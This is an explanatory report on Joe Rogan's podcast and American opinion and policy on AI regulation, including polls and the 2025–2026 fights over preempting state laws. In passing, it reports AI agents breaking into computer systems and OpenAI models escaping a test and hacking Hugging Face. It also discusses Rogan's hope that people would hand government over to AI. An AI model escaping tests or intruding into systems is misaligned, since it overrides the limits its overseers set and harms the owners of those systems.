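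Democrats had more confidence than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI under Biden, but less by February 2026. In April 2023, 50 percent of Democrats and 31 percent of Republicans had at least some confidence that the government could regulate AI properly, according to Fox News' *Regulate AI?*, a poll of 1,004 registered voters. Between 2024 and February 2026, the share with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively fell from 70 to 61 percent among Republicans and rose from 54 to 74 percent among Democrats, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026).

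This doesn't prove that people were following cues, because a Democrat who distrusts Trump has an ordinary reason to expect his administration to regulate badly. The change in views of AI companies is better evidence, because Trump's election did not change who ran them. In 2024 Pew found almost no party difference in distrust of the companies (60 percent of Republicans and 59 percent of Democrats), but by 2026 Democrats were 12 points more distrustful. Rankings reported by The Washington Times (2026) show the same split opening over those two years. In a monthly series, *Support for AI Development* (2024) found that Republican support for developing AI passed Democratic support in December 2024, the month after the election. It suggests that people may like powerful technology more when their own party is in charge. Several technology executives had also moved closer to Trump by then, so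 Democrats may have been reacting to what the executives did.

Other surveys from 2026 differ on the size of the gap. It is small in Fox News's survey and in *The AI Safety Majority*, by the AI Policy Institute, a group that campaigns for safety rules. It is much larger in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in the Georgia poll, and in an AP-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

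| Survey | Sample | Position | Republicans | Democrats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 5,119 adults | Little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 53% | 65% |
| Fox News, May 2026 | 1,002 registered voters | Rules should put protecting the public before promoting innovation | 77% | 83% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | The most powerful systems need a guaranteed off switch | 83% | 88% |
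| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 1,320 adults | Government has done "too little" to regulate AI | 58% | 80% |
| AP-NORC in Los Angeles Times, October 2026 | US adults | AI is developing "too fast" | About half | About three-quarters |
| The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, October 2026 | 1,000 likely voters in Georgia | Government should do more to regulate AI, rather than leave it to companies | 61% | 82% |

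Wording probably explains much of the difference. Respondents give up nothing by supporting an off switch, and people tend to agree with statements an interviewer reads to them. Asking whether the government has done too little also leads people to judge the president. The AI Policy Institute's full report, *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), gives an example of how sensitive the answers are: 57 percent supported banning local data centers, but only 38 percent did when the survey offered safety standards as an alternative.

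The parties had converged on general worry by 2025, but Democrats have since become more critical of the companies, the government and the pace of development. The gap did not clearly grow during 2026. Annenberg found a 24-point difference between the parties in February and March on whether the government had done too little, and a 22-point difference in the summer, a change well within sampling error. Most Republicans, like most Democrats, still thought the government had done too little.

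Views on AI competition with China may also have become more partisan. In July 2024, 75 percent of each party preferred a careful, controlled approach over moving ahead as fast as possible, according to Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026). Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) still found a majority for stricter rules in April 2026, but Republicans were clearly more opposed to regulation. The two polls asked different questions, so part of the apparent change may not be real.

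### Experiments with parties and speakers

Polls can't separate the effect of a cue from everything else that distinguishes Democrats from Republicans. An experiment can, by describing the same AI policy to everyone and randomly telling some people that Democrats proposed it, others that Republicans did, and others nothing about who proposed it. Such experiments on AI safety policy are scarce. One of the closest is *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation* (Mitts and Raviv, 2024), which randomly varied both the message and its source in a representative US survey. The messages were about racial bias, automation and the social effects of chatbots, not about losing control of AI, and the study's summary gives no effect sizes.

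*What voters want on AI from Trump* (2024) reports a July 2024 poll in which 30 percent of Biden voters and 31 percent of Trump voters favored the strictest approach to regulating AI. Yet Republicans were 20 points more likely than Democrats to want to repeal Biden's executive order on AI. Biden's name may account for much of that gap, but someone can also want strict rules and dislike that particular order. Only random assignment could distinguish between these explanations.

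In *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), participants read about candidates from one party or the other using AI deceptively. This increased support for stopping AI development but did little damage to the reputation of the party responsible. Among 1,477 participants who mostly favored Republicans, about 41 percent agreed that people should immediately stop developing and using powerful AI, even though Republican leaders mostly wanted to speed AI up.

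Research on other subjects shows that cues from Trump can shift Republicans' opinions. He had supported both liberal and conservative positions on many issues, so in *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope told some Republicans that he held the liberal position and others that he held the conservative one. On average, Republicans moved toward whichever position they heard was his. He has also given cues in both directions on AI, calling the warnings a hoax and then signing an accord with the companies about safety.

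But people who know their party leader's position can still be persuaded by arguments against it. Tappin, Rand and Adam Berinsky tested 24 policy issues in a study published in 2023. Participants who were told the position of their party's leader, Trump or Biden, moved toward it, often by more than an argument moved them. Yet arguments against that position were about as persuasive to them as to people who weren't told it. In the chatbot experiment, a cue did weaken persuasion. That cue attacked the speaker's honesty, while Tappin and his colleagues only told people that their leader disagreed. If this difference explains the results, a guest on Rogan's show becomes less persuasive when listeners doubt his honesty than when they learn that their party disagrees with him.

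### Divisions inside each party

Listeners often can't get a clear answer about what their own political side thinks about AI. Andreessen and David Sacks represent the technology investors on the right, who want few rules and rapid development. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist and the host of the podcast *War Room*, represents populists who think the same investors are building something dangerous at ordinary people's expense. In October 2025, Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, both signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

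Republican officeholders are also divided. Florida Governor Ron DeSantis tried to pass an AI "bill of rights", while the Trump administration told Utah Republicans that it opposed their AI safety bill, according to POLITICO's *Poll* (2026). Dean Ball, the lead author of Trump's AI Action Plan, told POLITICO that Republican voters "by and large are not buying" the idea that no regulation is best.

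Surveys by the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, support him. *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025) reports the institute's June 2025 survey on a proposal in Congress to stop states from regulating AI. Trump voters opposed the proposal by 44 percent to 23, and Harris voters by 65 to 14. A third of Trump voters were unsure, compared with a fifth of Harris voters, as one would expect given the conflicting signals from leaders on the right. In the institute's *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*, voters agreed more strongly with statements about AI by Pope Leo XIV and Senator Josh Hawley than with one by Andreessen. The statements also differed in content, so this comparison doesn't show how much the names mattered.

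The investors seemed to lose some influence in autumn 2026. Wright told Shapira that Sacks had been pushed out as Trump's AI adviser, partly because Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, found him intrusive. Wright cited an unnamed source and added that Sacks reportedly still had influence. Greg Brockman of OpenAI also backed out of a second $25 million donation to Leading the Future, the political committee he had helped start.

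On the left, the main division is between Democrats who want to restrain technology companies and those friendlier to them. Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier, who write about technology and democracy, say in the Berkman Klein Center's *How AI could drive 2026 midterm elections* (2025) that the party has emphasized consumer protection and resisted concentrated corporate power, although the influence of its corporate wing rises and falls. California's SB 1047 showed this division in 2024. A Democratic state senator, Scott Wiener, wrote the bill, Nancy Pelosi opposed it, and a Democratic governor vetoed it.

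People on the left also disagree about which danger is real. Some, like Suresh Venkatasubramanian, worry about discrimination rather than extinction. Others suspect companies encourage talk of extinction because it makes their products sound powerful. Bernie Sanders, by contrast, brought Chinese and American computer scientists together in 2026 to warn about AI. A left-wing listener can therefore see Yampolskiy as an ally against the companies or as someone who helps promote their products.

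### Whether AI is a partisan subject yet

Some researchers think it is too early to focus on cues, because AI isn't yet either party's issue and people respond mostly to what they hear about it. Voters don't seem to see either party as clearly better on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, about four in ten Americans trusted neither party on the issue, and nearly two in ten trusted both equally. Fox News (2026) found in April that 51 percent thought Democrats would handle AI better and 46 percent thought Republicans would, a difference within the margin of error.

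Democrats and Republicans also give similar answers when asked whether AI threatens humanity. Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues (2025), in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, found in April 2025 that 60 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans believed it does. Strict regulation was supported by 66 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans, and party made no significant difference once they adjusted for ideology, age and other characteristics. That last result is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because most Democrats are liberal and most Republicans conservative, so adjusting for ideology removes much of the difference between the parties.

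A University of Maryland survey of 1,202 adults comes closer to testing how people respond to the content of arguments, because participants considered arguments on both sides. Majorities agreed that regulation might stifle innovation, but larger majorities agreed that preventing harm was better than reacting to it. After considering the arguments, 84 percent of Republicans and 81 percent of Democrats supported government certification of AI systems, according to RCR Wireless' *UMD survey finds bipartisan support for AI regulation* (2025). Battiston, Boffa and colleagues found in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026) that political statements with no party attached also changed which policies people wanted.

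This evidence shows that people can respond to arguments about AI, but not that they would ignore a clear signal from their party. Zaller's theory also predicts little division while leaders within each side contradict one another. *How new issues become polarized*, a study of legislators in the early years of AI policy, found broad support in both parties, partly because there were no established partisan cues. It lists conditions that could end the agreement, such as disputes over which policy tools to use and rival definitions of the problem, which Rogan's guests already offer.

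Despite the agreement, there are also signs that opinion is dividing by party. Sophie Borwein and colleagues surveyed about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada and divided them into four groups by how they expected AI to affect the economy. Dolan (2026) reports in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* that people who saw a threat wanted to delay or prevent job losses, while optimists preferred retraining, and that these beliefs tended to follow existing party preferences. The rival view therefore mostly holds for beliefs about whether AI is dangerous, since party still predicts little there, but it is less convincing on whom to trust with the problem, because Democrats and Republicans have moved apart on that question since 2024.

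A vote in Congress on a federal AI law could give listeners the partisan cue they now lack. They will have less reason to think of AI safety as one party's cause if both parties support the law, but if the parties split over it, even people who have never heard of alignment will know which party is on which side.

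## Rogan's objections to Republican AI policy, 2025–2026

On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a Republican budget bill of a clause that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Rogan had attacked the clause on his show four weeks earlier, although he had endorsed Trump the previous November and the bill was Trump's main legislative project. In September 2026 he again sounded far more worried about AI than the president did.

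### The ten-year ban

Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee added the clause in May 2025. It would have barred state and local governments from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce, according to AllSides' *Trump's 'Big, Beautiful Bill' Contains Controversial Block of States' Rights* (2025). States could have kept laws that helped companies deploy AI.

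Fortune (2025) reported that AI companies had lobbied for light, uniform rules. Congressional supporters of a ban on state AI laws argued that a patchwork of rules would slow innovation and hurt the United States in its competition with China, according to Poynter (2025). They had a point, because developers usually offer the same model everywhere, so one large, strict state can in effect set the rules for the whole country. Vice President JD Vance told the podcaster Theo Von that he could "kind of go both ways" on the ban because he didn't want California's progressive regulations to control AI (Media Matters, *Theo Von calls AI provision in GOP's One Big Beautiful Bill*).

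But Congress offered no federal rules to replace the state ones. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, objected that preemption is supposed to resolve conflicts between federal and state law, and that the federal government cannot both refuse to act and stop the states from acting. Gaia Bernstein, a law professor at Seton Hall, told PolitiFact that ten years is "a whole generation" for children.

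Rogan brought up the ban in #2331, released on June 3, 2025. He and his guest, Jesse Michels, the host of American Alchemy, mostly discussed UFOs and antigravity. On AI, Michels worried that an AGI might trade on the markets and gather wealth for itself, and he suggested that a panel of experts review major breakthroughs. Rogan then objected to the ban, according to Shortform's *#2331*. He was appalled by it but did not connect it with investors such as Andreessen, who had complained to him on the show about Biden's AI policy six months earlier.

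### How the Senate removed it

Republicans put the ban in a budget bill because such a bill needs only 51 votes in the Senate, while opponents can block most other bills unless 60 senators vote to end debate. But every part of a budget bill must mainly concern the budget, and Senator John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, doubted in mid-May that the ban would qualify.

Senate Republicans therefore rewrote the ban so that states would lose federal broadband funds if they regulated AI. Caldwell (2025) reported in *‘Big, Beautiful Bill’ Could Be Killed by This Under-the-Radar Disagreement* that the Senate parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, accepted a version of this in June. The ban had passed the test that Cornyn expected it to fail, so its opponents had to defeat it politically.

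Those opponents had organized before Rogan spoke. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had written to Congress opposing the ban in mid-May. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, had voted for the bill in the House but wrote on June 3 that she would have voted no if she had known about the clause. By late June she was threatening to vote against the final bill, according to Caldwell's *Could Artificial Intelligence Regulation Fight Doom ‘Big, Beautiful Bill’?* (2025). Seventeen Republican governors also asked congressional leaders to drop the ban.

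Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee then decided the matter. Her state had passed a law in 2024 that protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices. On June 29 she agreed with Senator Ted Cruz on a five-year ban with exceptions, but she backed out the next day after child-safety groups and others objected that the exceptions were too weak. Her amendment to remove the ban passed hours later. In an article reproduced in her office's *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win* (2025), she called the result a victory for "Children, Creators, and Conservatives". Cruz and other supporters of the ban voted to remove it once they knew they had lost, so the margin was larger than the actual opposition.

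Rogan may have helped defeat the ban, but the dates don't show that he did. Greene posted her objection on the day his episode came out, and she may not have heard it. Vance told Von in an episode released on June 7 that he did not think the ban would survive, but Cornyn had expressed doubt three weeks earlier. Blackburn was still willing to accept a five-year ban almost four weeks after Rogan's remarks. A senator crediting the show, or a surge of calls to Senate offices just after the episode, would be better evidence.

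Rogan disagreed with Trump's technology allies and most House Republicans, but he agreed with many Republican governors and with the plurality of Trump voters who opposed the ban.

### Preemption since the vote

The Trump administration next tried to override state laws without Congress. Under the Constitution, federal law overrides state law, but a presidential order mainly instructs federal officials, so Trump's December 2025 order relied on lawsuits and money. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argued that a president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). That article describes most of the later steps in the table.

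| Proposal | Effect on state AI laws | Position at the start of December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Budget clause, May 2025 | States could not enforce them for ten years | Removed by the Senate |
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | Justice Department lawyers challenge them, and states with "onerous" laws lose some broadband money | No court had settled how far this can go |
| Federal Trade Commission statement, July 2026 | The agency would treat a state law as void where it conflicts with federal regulation | Still a proposal |
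| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | States could not add duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports | Under revision in the House |
| Revision of the FRONTIER Act, November 2026 | Only laws weaker than the federal one would give way | Full text unpublished |

The order had some effect without a court victory. The Justice Department and Musk's xAI both sued over Colorado's AI law, and Colorado replaced it with a weaker one before any judge ruled. The White House also pressured Republicans, telling Utah's Senate in February 2026 that a safety bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, was "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Fiefia then challenged a sitting Republican senator in a primary and won with 69.5 percent of the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*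 (2026). Other issues may have influenced the vote, but the bill clearly did not prevent him from winning.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft in June 2026 that would have preempted state laws for three years. Later that month, 203 state lawmakers signed a letter against a three-year freeze. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said at a December debate described in Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

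At the same debate, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, gave an example of the patchwork problem. Some online safety laws require companies to verify a user's age but restrict the personal information they may keep for doing so. His group estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue, which depends on the group's assumption that preemption would speed up the adoption of AI. Schruers also said that companies wanted preemption as a means to a consistent national standard, which the 2025 ban would not have provided.

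Trahan's revision would make the federal law a minimum. If Congress gave developers 30 days to report a serious incident, a state could still require a report within 15 days, as Fiefia's bill did, but could not allow 60. A state law that required faster reports but covered fewer kinds of incident would be harder to classify as stronger or weaker than the federal law.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not accepted her changes. Rogan does not appear to have commented on any of these later proposals.

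### The dispute of autumn 2026

By September 2026, AI agents had broken into real computer systems, and the heads of AI companies were asking for a slower pace. Dario Amodei made that case in an essay on September 12, and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies called for more regulation. Trump responded two days later that the idea of AI taking over the world was "a HOAX" and that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Shalev (2026) quotes the post in *Trump rejects the AI rules the AIs themselves asked for*.

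Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. Vance said the same day that the companies' request felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to The New Republic's *Trump and JD Vance Completely Shut Down Calls for AI Guardrails*. These two suspicions conflict. If strict rules would ruin the companies, their leaders were speaking against their own interests, which is a reason to take them more seriously. Vance had reason to be wary if the rules would protect the companies from competitors, but then Trump was wrong about bankruptcy.

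Rogan's next reported remarks on AI hardly fit either side. On September 17, *Joe Rogan's "crazy" idea for ending all wars* (Scribner, 2026) covered an episode in which he told the physicist Carlo Rovelli of his "crazy hope" that people would hand government work, including relations with other countries, to AI. He pointed to the "disastrous effects" of leaving this work to humans and asked Rovelli to imagine that all wars ended as soon as AI took charge. He conceded that AI taking over the world would be horrifying.

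The proposal assumes the outcome it is meant to produce. If Washington and Beijing each used an AI that served its own government, the two systems would be on opposite sides of the same dispute. A single AI in charge of both countries might prevent a war, but someone would have to choose its values, and neither country could safely overrule it. In effect, Rogan was hoping for the kind of quiet loss of control that Yampolskiy had warned him about, in which people voluntarily hand over decisions.

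On September 29, Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mark Zuckerberg said it included internal risk reviews, outside auditors and other controls, and Trump praised the companies' "self-policing", RadarOnline reported. The accord is voluntary, so companies that break it face embarrassment but no penalty.

The Sam Morril episode came out the same day, so Rogan was almost certainly not responding to the accord. "I think we're in trouble," he said. He thought people considered the problem manageable because AI was only breaking into websites, and asked, "but what about when they take over the power grid?" indy100 contrasted these remarks with Trump's talk of a hoax, but Rogan did not mention Trump in the passage it quoted.

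Rogan had a good point about complacency. Accelerationists expect small accidents to teach people what to fix, but those accidents may also lead people to assume that every accident will be small. His power grid example is also plausible, since human hackers cut power to roughly 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015. Workers restored it within hours by operating switches by hand, so causing a blackout is much easier than taking lasting control of a grid.

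Later that autumn, Rogan told Sam Tallent that OpenAI had removed safety features that kept its programs from inventing information or cheating, according to Lebanon24. The report does not identify the features, so the claim is hard to check. He also compared the AI race among the United States, China and Russia to the Manhattan Project, TSN reported. Obvious policy responses would include mandatory safety standards and an agreement among the three countries, but Rogan instead advised people to become self-reliant. RadarOnline's account of his November conversation with Bob Gymlan mentions no policy demand either.

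### Why his position seems to shift

In November 2024 Rogan seemed to sympathize with Andreessen, who said that Biden officials wanted to control AI through a few large companies. Six months later he was angry that states might not be allowed to regulate AI. These views are compatible, since someone can object both to federal officials choosing which companies survive and to Congress forbidding every state to act. But Rogan has never said this is his position, so other explanations are worth testing.

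Rogan's guests seem to affect how hopeful he sounds about AI and which remedy he considers, but they are not the source of his fear. He agreed with much of what both Masad and Yampolskiy said in consecutive episodes, and he was hopeful with Rovelli less than two weeks before he was alarmed with Morril. But neither Michels, who had come to talk mostly about UFOs, nor Morril, a comedian, was there to make a case about AI policy. Rogan also opened his 2023 episode with Lex Fridman by saying that ChatGPT scared him, before Fridman had mentioned it.

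Rogan's objections probably aren't just opposition to whoever holds power. His fear of AI dates from before his 2018 interview with Musk, and he was no less worried under Biden. In April 2026 he stood behind Trump at the White House for the order on psychedelic drugs, which he would have been unlikely to do if he automatically opposed those in power. He did turn against the Democrats while Biden was president, and against much of Trump's program within months of Trump's return. In November 2025 he also attacked a ban on hemp products in a spending bill that Trump had signed, saying "They slipped this thing in" and blaming lobbying by the alcohol industry, according to Marijuana Moment's *Joe Rogan Slams ‘Really Bad’ Federal Hemp Ban Trump Signed*.

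Rogan's record best fits a lasting fear of AI and a lasting distrust of government. He told Musk in 2018 that he did not want the government in charge, and he later doubted that a federal agency could do the job. His hope for an AI government also rests on a low opinion of human government. He doesn't support regulation in general either. When Andreessen returned in May 2026, he and Rogan criticized New York's mayor for singling out business leaders, according to Shortform's *#2501*.

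This explanation predicts little. Fear of AI is a reason to want rules, but distrust of government is a reason not to let anyone write them, so a person with both could support or oppose almost any bill. The explanation does help show why he spoke up in June 2025, because opposing the ban required no trust in a new agency and would only have left the states free to act.

### What he has endorsed, and who uses his words

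Rogan's clearest position on AI regulation is his opposition to the ten-year ban. He has supported a basic income for people who lose their jobs, but he does not appear to have endorsed licensing, mandatory testing, a pause or any particular safety bill. He can be specific about what he wants on other issues. Before the psychedelics order, he sent Trump information on the subject, and Trump replied by asking whether he wanted FDA approval. "Literally that quick," Rogan told reporters, according to RadarOnline.

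Journalists have used Rogan's AI remarks more than politicians seem to have. News sites quoted the Morril episode as a contrast to Trump, and Fox News Digital asked Amy Kremer about his idea of an AI government. Kremer chairs Humans First, a group that wants more human control over AI. She shares Rogan's fear of an AI takeover but disagreed with his idea, saying that AI is "a tool, not a governing authority" and is not accountable to the American people.

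Some people around Trump worried more about losing podcasters in general. On the All-In podcast, David Sacks said the administration had lost the support of several of them and suggested it should have given them seats at White House press conferences. Rogan rejected the idea. "How about real journalists?" he said, and called it a "sickness of society" that people treat podcasters' opinions as so important.

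## What the episodes can be shown to have changed

An episode about AI could draw attention to the subject or change what listeners believe, how they vote or spend money, or the law. View counts and search data can show attention. To show a change in belief, researchers have to question people before and after they listen and compare them with similar people who didn't. Votes and donations leave records, but linking them to an episode takes the same kind of comparison. The best evidence of an effect on policy would be testimony or documents from the people who made the decision. Rogan's own view that people take podcasters' opinions too seriously doesn't settle how much his show has changed.

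### Views and searches

A typical episode gets two to four million views on YouTube, while Donald Trump's interview in October 2024 got about 52 million, according to Calf Kicker's *Entertainment Strategist Argues Donald Trump Made Joe Rogan Into A Viral Star*. JD Vance and Elon Musk had the next most viewed episodes. The strategist thinks Trump brought Rogan an audience more than Rogan brought one to Trump. If so, a high count for a Musk episode may reflect Musk's fame more than interest in AI.

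View counts also don't measure how many listeners an episode persuaded. One person can play an episode several times or stop after a few minutes, and YouTube's count leaves out Spotify and Apple. In tracking data from Ash and colleagues, people aged 19 to 28 who played any Rogan content between January 2023 and October 2025 averaged only 2.2 hours of it on YouTube and Spotify, about the length of the 134-minute Yampolskiy interview. Since devoted fans raise that average, many of the others must have heard much less than one full episode.

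As a hypothetical example, an interview might get three million views from two million people, a quarter of whom finish it. If half of those who finish already feared AI, the full argument could have newly alarmed at most 250,000 people, and some of them will have found it unconvincing.

Searches are a better sign that someone wanted to know more, but interest can fade quickly. Ash and colleagues found that Google searches for Rogan rose in an area in the quarter it hosted a UFC event. By the next quarter, any remaining rise was too small to distinguish from chance.

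Other events could also explain a rise in searches after an episode. The Yampolskiy episode came out on July 3, 2025, two days after the Senate voted on state AI laws and five days before Grok praised Hitler, and either event could have increased searches about AI danger that week. A rise in searches for Yampolskiy's name would be better evidence of the episode's effect. Name searches would be poor evidence for the Harris brothers, because their report on superintelligence came out in the same month as their second appearance.

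News coverage spreads the claims further. Gizmodo wrote about the Yampolskiy interview, and indy100 and RadarOnline repeated Rogan's own warnings in autumn 2026. But readers of articles like these get a few alarming sentences and little of the argument behind them.

### How warnings about AI affect beliefs

No published experiment appears to have used one of Rogan's AI episodes. The nearest evidence comes from tests of other warnings, most of them far shorter.

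*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments, with 10,800 participants in total, that randomly assigned people to read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, its present harms, or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about harms such as bias and misinformation. Overall, participants still worried more about the present harms. So Yampolskiy could alarm a listener about catastrophe without making them less worried about jobs, although two hours of conversation may affect people differently from a headline.

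Earlier tests found large changes but used weaker methods. In December 2022 a Dutch campaign group showed 500 people one of ten articles or videos, including a video of Musk's warnings. Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* reports that their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent. The test had no control group, and participants answered the same question twice in one sitting, so some may have raised their estimate because they thought the researchers wanted them to.

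In a follow-up with 350 Americans in April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory tested two articles from Time magazine. One, by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, raised the average estimate by 11 percentage points. The other, by Yampolskiy and the Observatory's director, Otto Barten, raised it by about four. Trust in the outlet doesn't explain the difference, since both appeared in Time, but chance might, because only 50 people read each article. The researchers listed podcasts among the formats that still needed testing.

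A public event at Harvard was closer to Rogan's format, with a talk followed by a two-sided conversation. Attendees' median estimate of existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50 to 70 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). They had chosen to attend and were already far more worried than most of the public. Those who knew the subject well changed their estimates less. If Rogan's listeners are similar, another warning may have little effect on regulars who have heard them since 2018, but it could change a newcomer's views a lot.

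The speaker seems to matter too. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious held focus groups in which conservatives and liberals turned a dial to show how they felt about a message as they heard it. In the first round, they heard that people should worry because Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were worried. Liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives did not, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). In the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of how OpenAI's models had escaped a test and hacked the company Hugging Face. Participants, most of whom had not heard of the incident, then found catastrophe much more plausible.

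Engagious did not assign people to the messages at random, and it made other changes between rounds, such as acknowledging that the risks sound like science fiction. But the result is a reason to doubt the persuasiveness of one of Yampolskiy's favorite arguments, that even the heads of AI companies expect disaster. That argument may work worst on conservatives, who make up much of Rogan's news audience. Rogan's remark to Sam Morril about AI agents breaking into websites may have been more persuasive, because it was about something that had already happened.

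Warnings about extinction also compete with more familiar fears. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme, while jobs and children were the strongest. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* reports that, in a study of 1,794 people, a story about one victim raised concern more than statistics about the same danger. Rogan tells that kind of story about a mechanic who loses his purpose, but nobody can yet tell one about a victim of superintelligence.

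Fear alone may not lead people to support AI regulation. An Oxford master's dissertation, summarized in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, tested emotional appeals on 1,200 Americans. Fear and a credible message made them see more risk, but conveying that regulation could work seemed even more important for building support for it. Rogan often leaves this message out, as when he told Sam Tallent that it was too late to stop AI.

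### Paying people to follow creators

The best experiment on online personalities was not about AI. For *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), Chmel, Kim and colleagues recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 and encouraged some to follow five progressive creators between August and December 2024. Some participants were offered $20 every two weeks for answering questions about the creators' videos, and this group watched an average of 11 to 15 videos from each creator.

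The participants' views moved left by about 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. If answers on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 25 points, the average would move by 2.5 to 5 points. That is a small change for one person, but larger than most campaign advertising achieves. The participants also gave more of their donations to liberal causes, but they were no more likely to vote, protest or otherwise take part in politics.

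Creators who rarely discussed politics changed participants' policy views about as much as openly political creators did, despite making far fewer political videos. Participants also found them more trustworthy. Chmel and colleagues name Rogan as a creator who may gain trust this way, since he mostly talks about other things. But the creators in the study made short videos with a consistent message, while Rogan may release an interview with an optimist and, two days later, one with Yampolskiy.

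### People who choose to listen

A survey that found Rogan's listeners more worried about AI than other people would not prove that the show had worried them, because people choose whether to listen. A man who already distrusts AI companies may listen because he enjoys hearing Rogan attack them. He would appear in the survey as a worried listener even if the show had never changed his mind.

Statistical adjustments only partly solve this. *From Punchlines to Politics* (Rasheed, Cuddy and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,600 adults and found that listening to Rogan predicted a vote for Trump in 2024, after accounting for party, other media and 2020 vote. *Listening to Joe Rogan was a stronger predictor of a Trump vote* (Petrova, 2026) reports that only a 2020 vote for Trump was a stronger predictor. But someone who lost faith in the Democrats in 2022 might have both started listening to Rogan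 and voted for Trump for that reason, and adjusting for their 2020 vote would not capture that change. The researchers accept that their survey cannot prove cause. The result also rests on about 160 people, because fewer than 10 percent of the sample listened even occasionally.

Other comparisons have the same problem. Listening to the show strongly predicts belief in extraterrestrial UFOs, according to PsyPost's *Listening to Joe Rogan predicts belief in extraterrestrial UFOs study finds*. Rogan may persuade people that aliens visit Earth, but people who already believe it also have a reason to listen to his interviews about aliens.

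Listeners' own accounts of what influenced them are weak evidence of a podcast's effect. In an Echelon poll, 55 percent of voters who had heard Trump on a podcast said that it influenced their vote, according to Humorism's *You'll Never Guess Which Podcasters Took Ad Money from a Trump's Allies*. But they cannot know how they would have voted otherwise, and some may have meant only that the interview made them more certain of their choice. Podcast critic Nicholas Quah warned after the election against overselling the effect of podcasts and said we may never know how large it was, Poynter reported.

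### Moving opinion or mirroring it

Rogan may only mirror opinion. Stecula and colleagues found that his listeners distrusted institutions across party lines, which could be why they chose him. His turns against public health authorities and later against Trump also coincided with wider shifts in opinion.

Timing can help separate the two explanations. Hot Air's *Joe Rogan's listeners have become wary of coronavirus vaccines* (2021) reports that regular listeners were less willing than other people to get vaccinated against COVID-19, but only in the survey waves of December 2020 and February 2021. Rogan had begun to express more doubts around then. If the show just attracted people who disliked vaccines, the gap should have appeared earlier. But regulators had also just authorized the first vaccines, so people who distrust the government may have become reluctant then regardless of what Rogan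 said.

The study of UFC events is stronger, since simple mirroring can't easily explain why its effect on young men's votes reversed when Rogan changed candidates. Ash and colleagues also found no effect in same-year primaries where neither Sanders nor Trump was running. This suggests that young men responded to Rogan's support for a particular candidate rather than to a general political outlook. He has made no comparable recommendation on AI, and his remarks about it range from alarm to hope, so his influence there is probably weaker than the voting results suggest.

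National polls are too imprecise to show whether the episodes changed opinion. Republican concern about AI fell between 2023 and 2025, while Rogan was broadcasting warnings from Musk and the Harris brothers, but only 22 percent of Republicans regularly get news from him. If he had made an extra one in ten of that group more concerned than excited, the share among all Republicans would have risen by about two percentage points, which other events could easily hide.

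The clearest change in behavior after an episode about AI or automation is the jump in donors to Andrew Yang in 2019. But those donors were a small and unusually motivated group, and other publicity may also have reached them.

Rogan could also affect policy without persuading his audience. His exchange with Trump before the order on psychedelic drugs is much more direct evidence of influence than the timing of the Senate's vote on state AI laws.

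### A study of one episode

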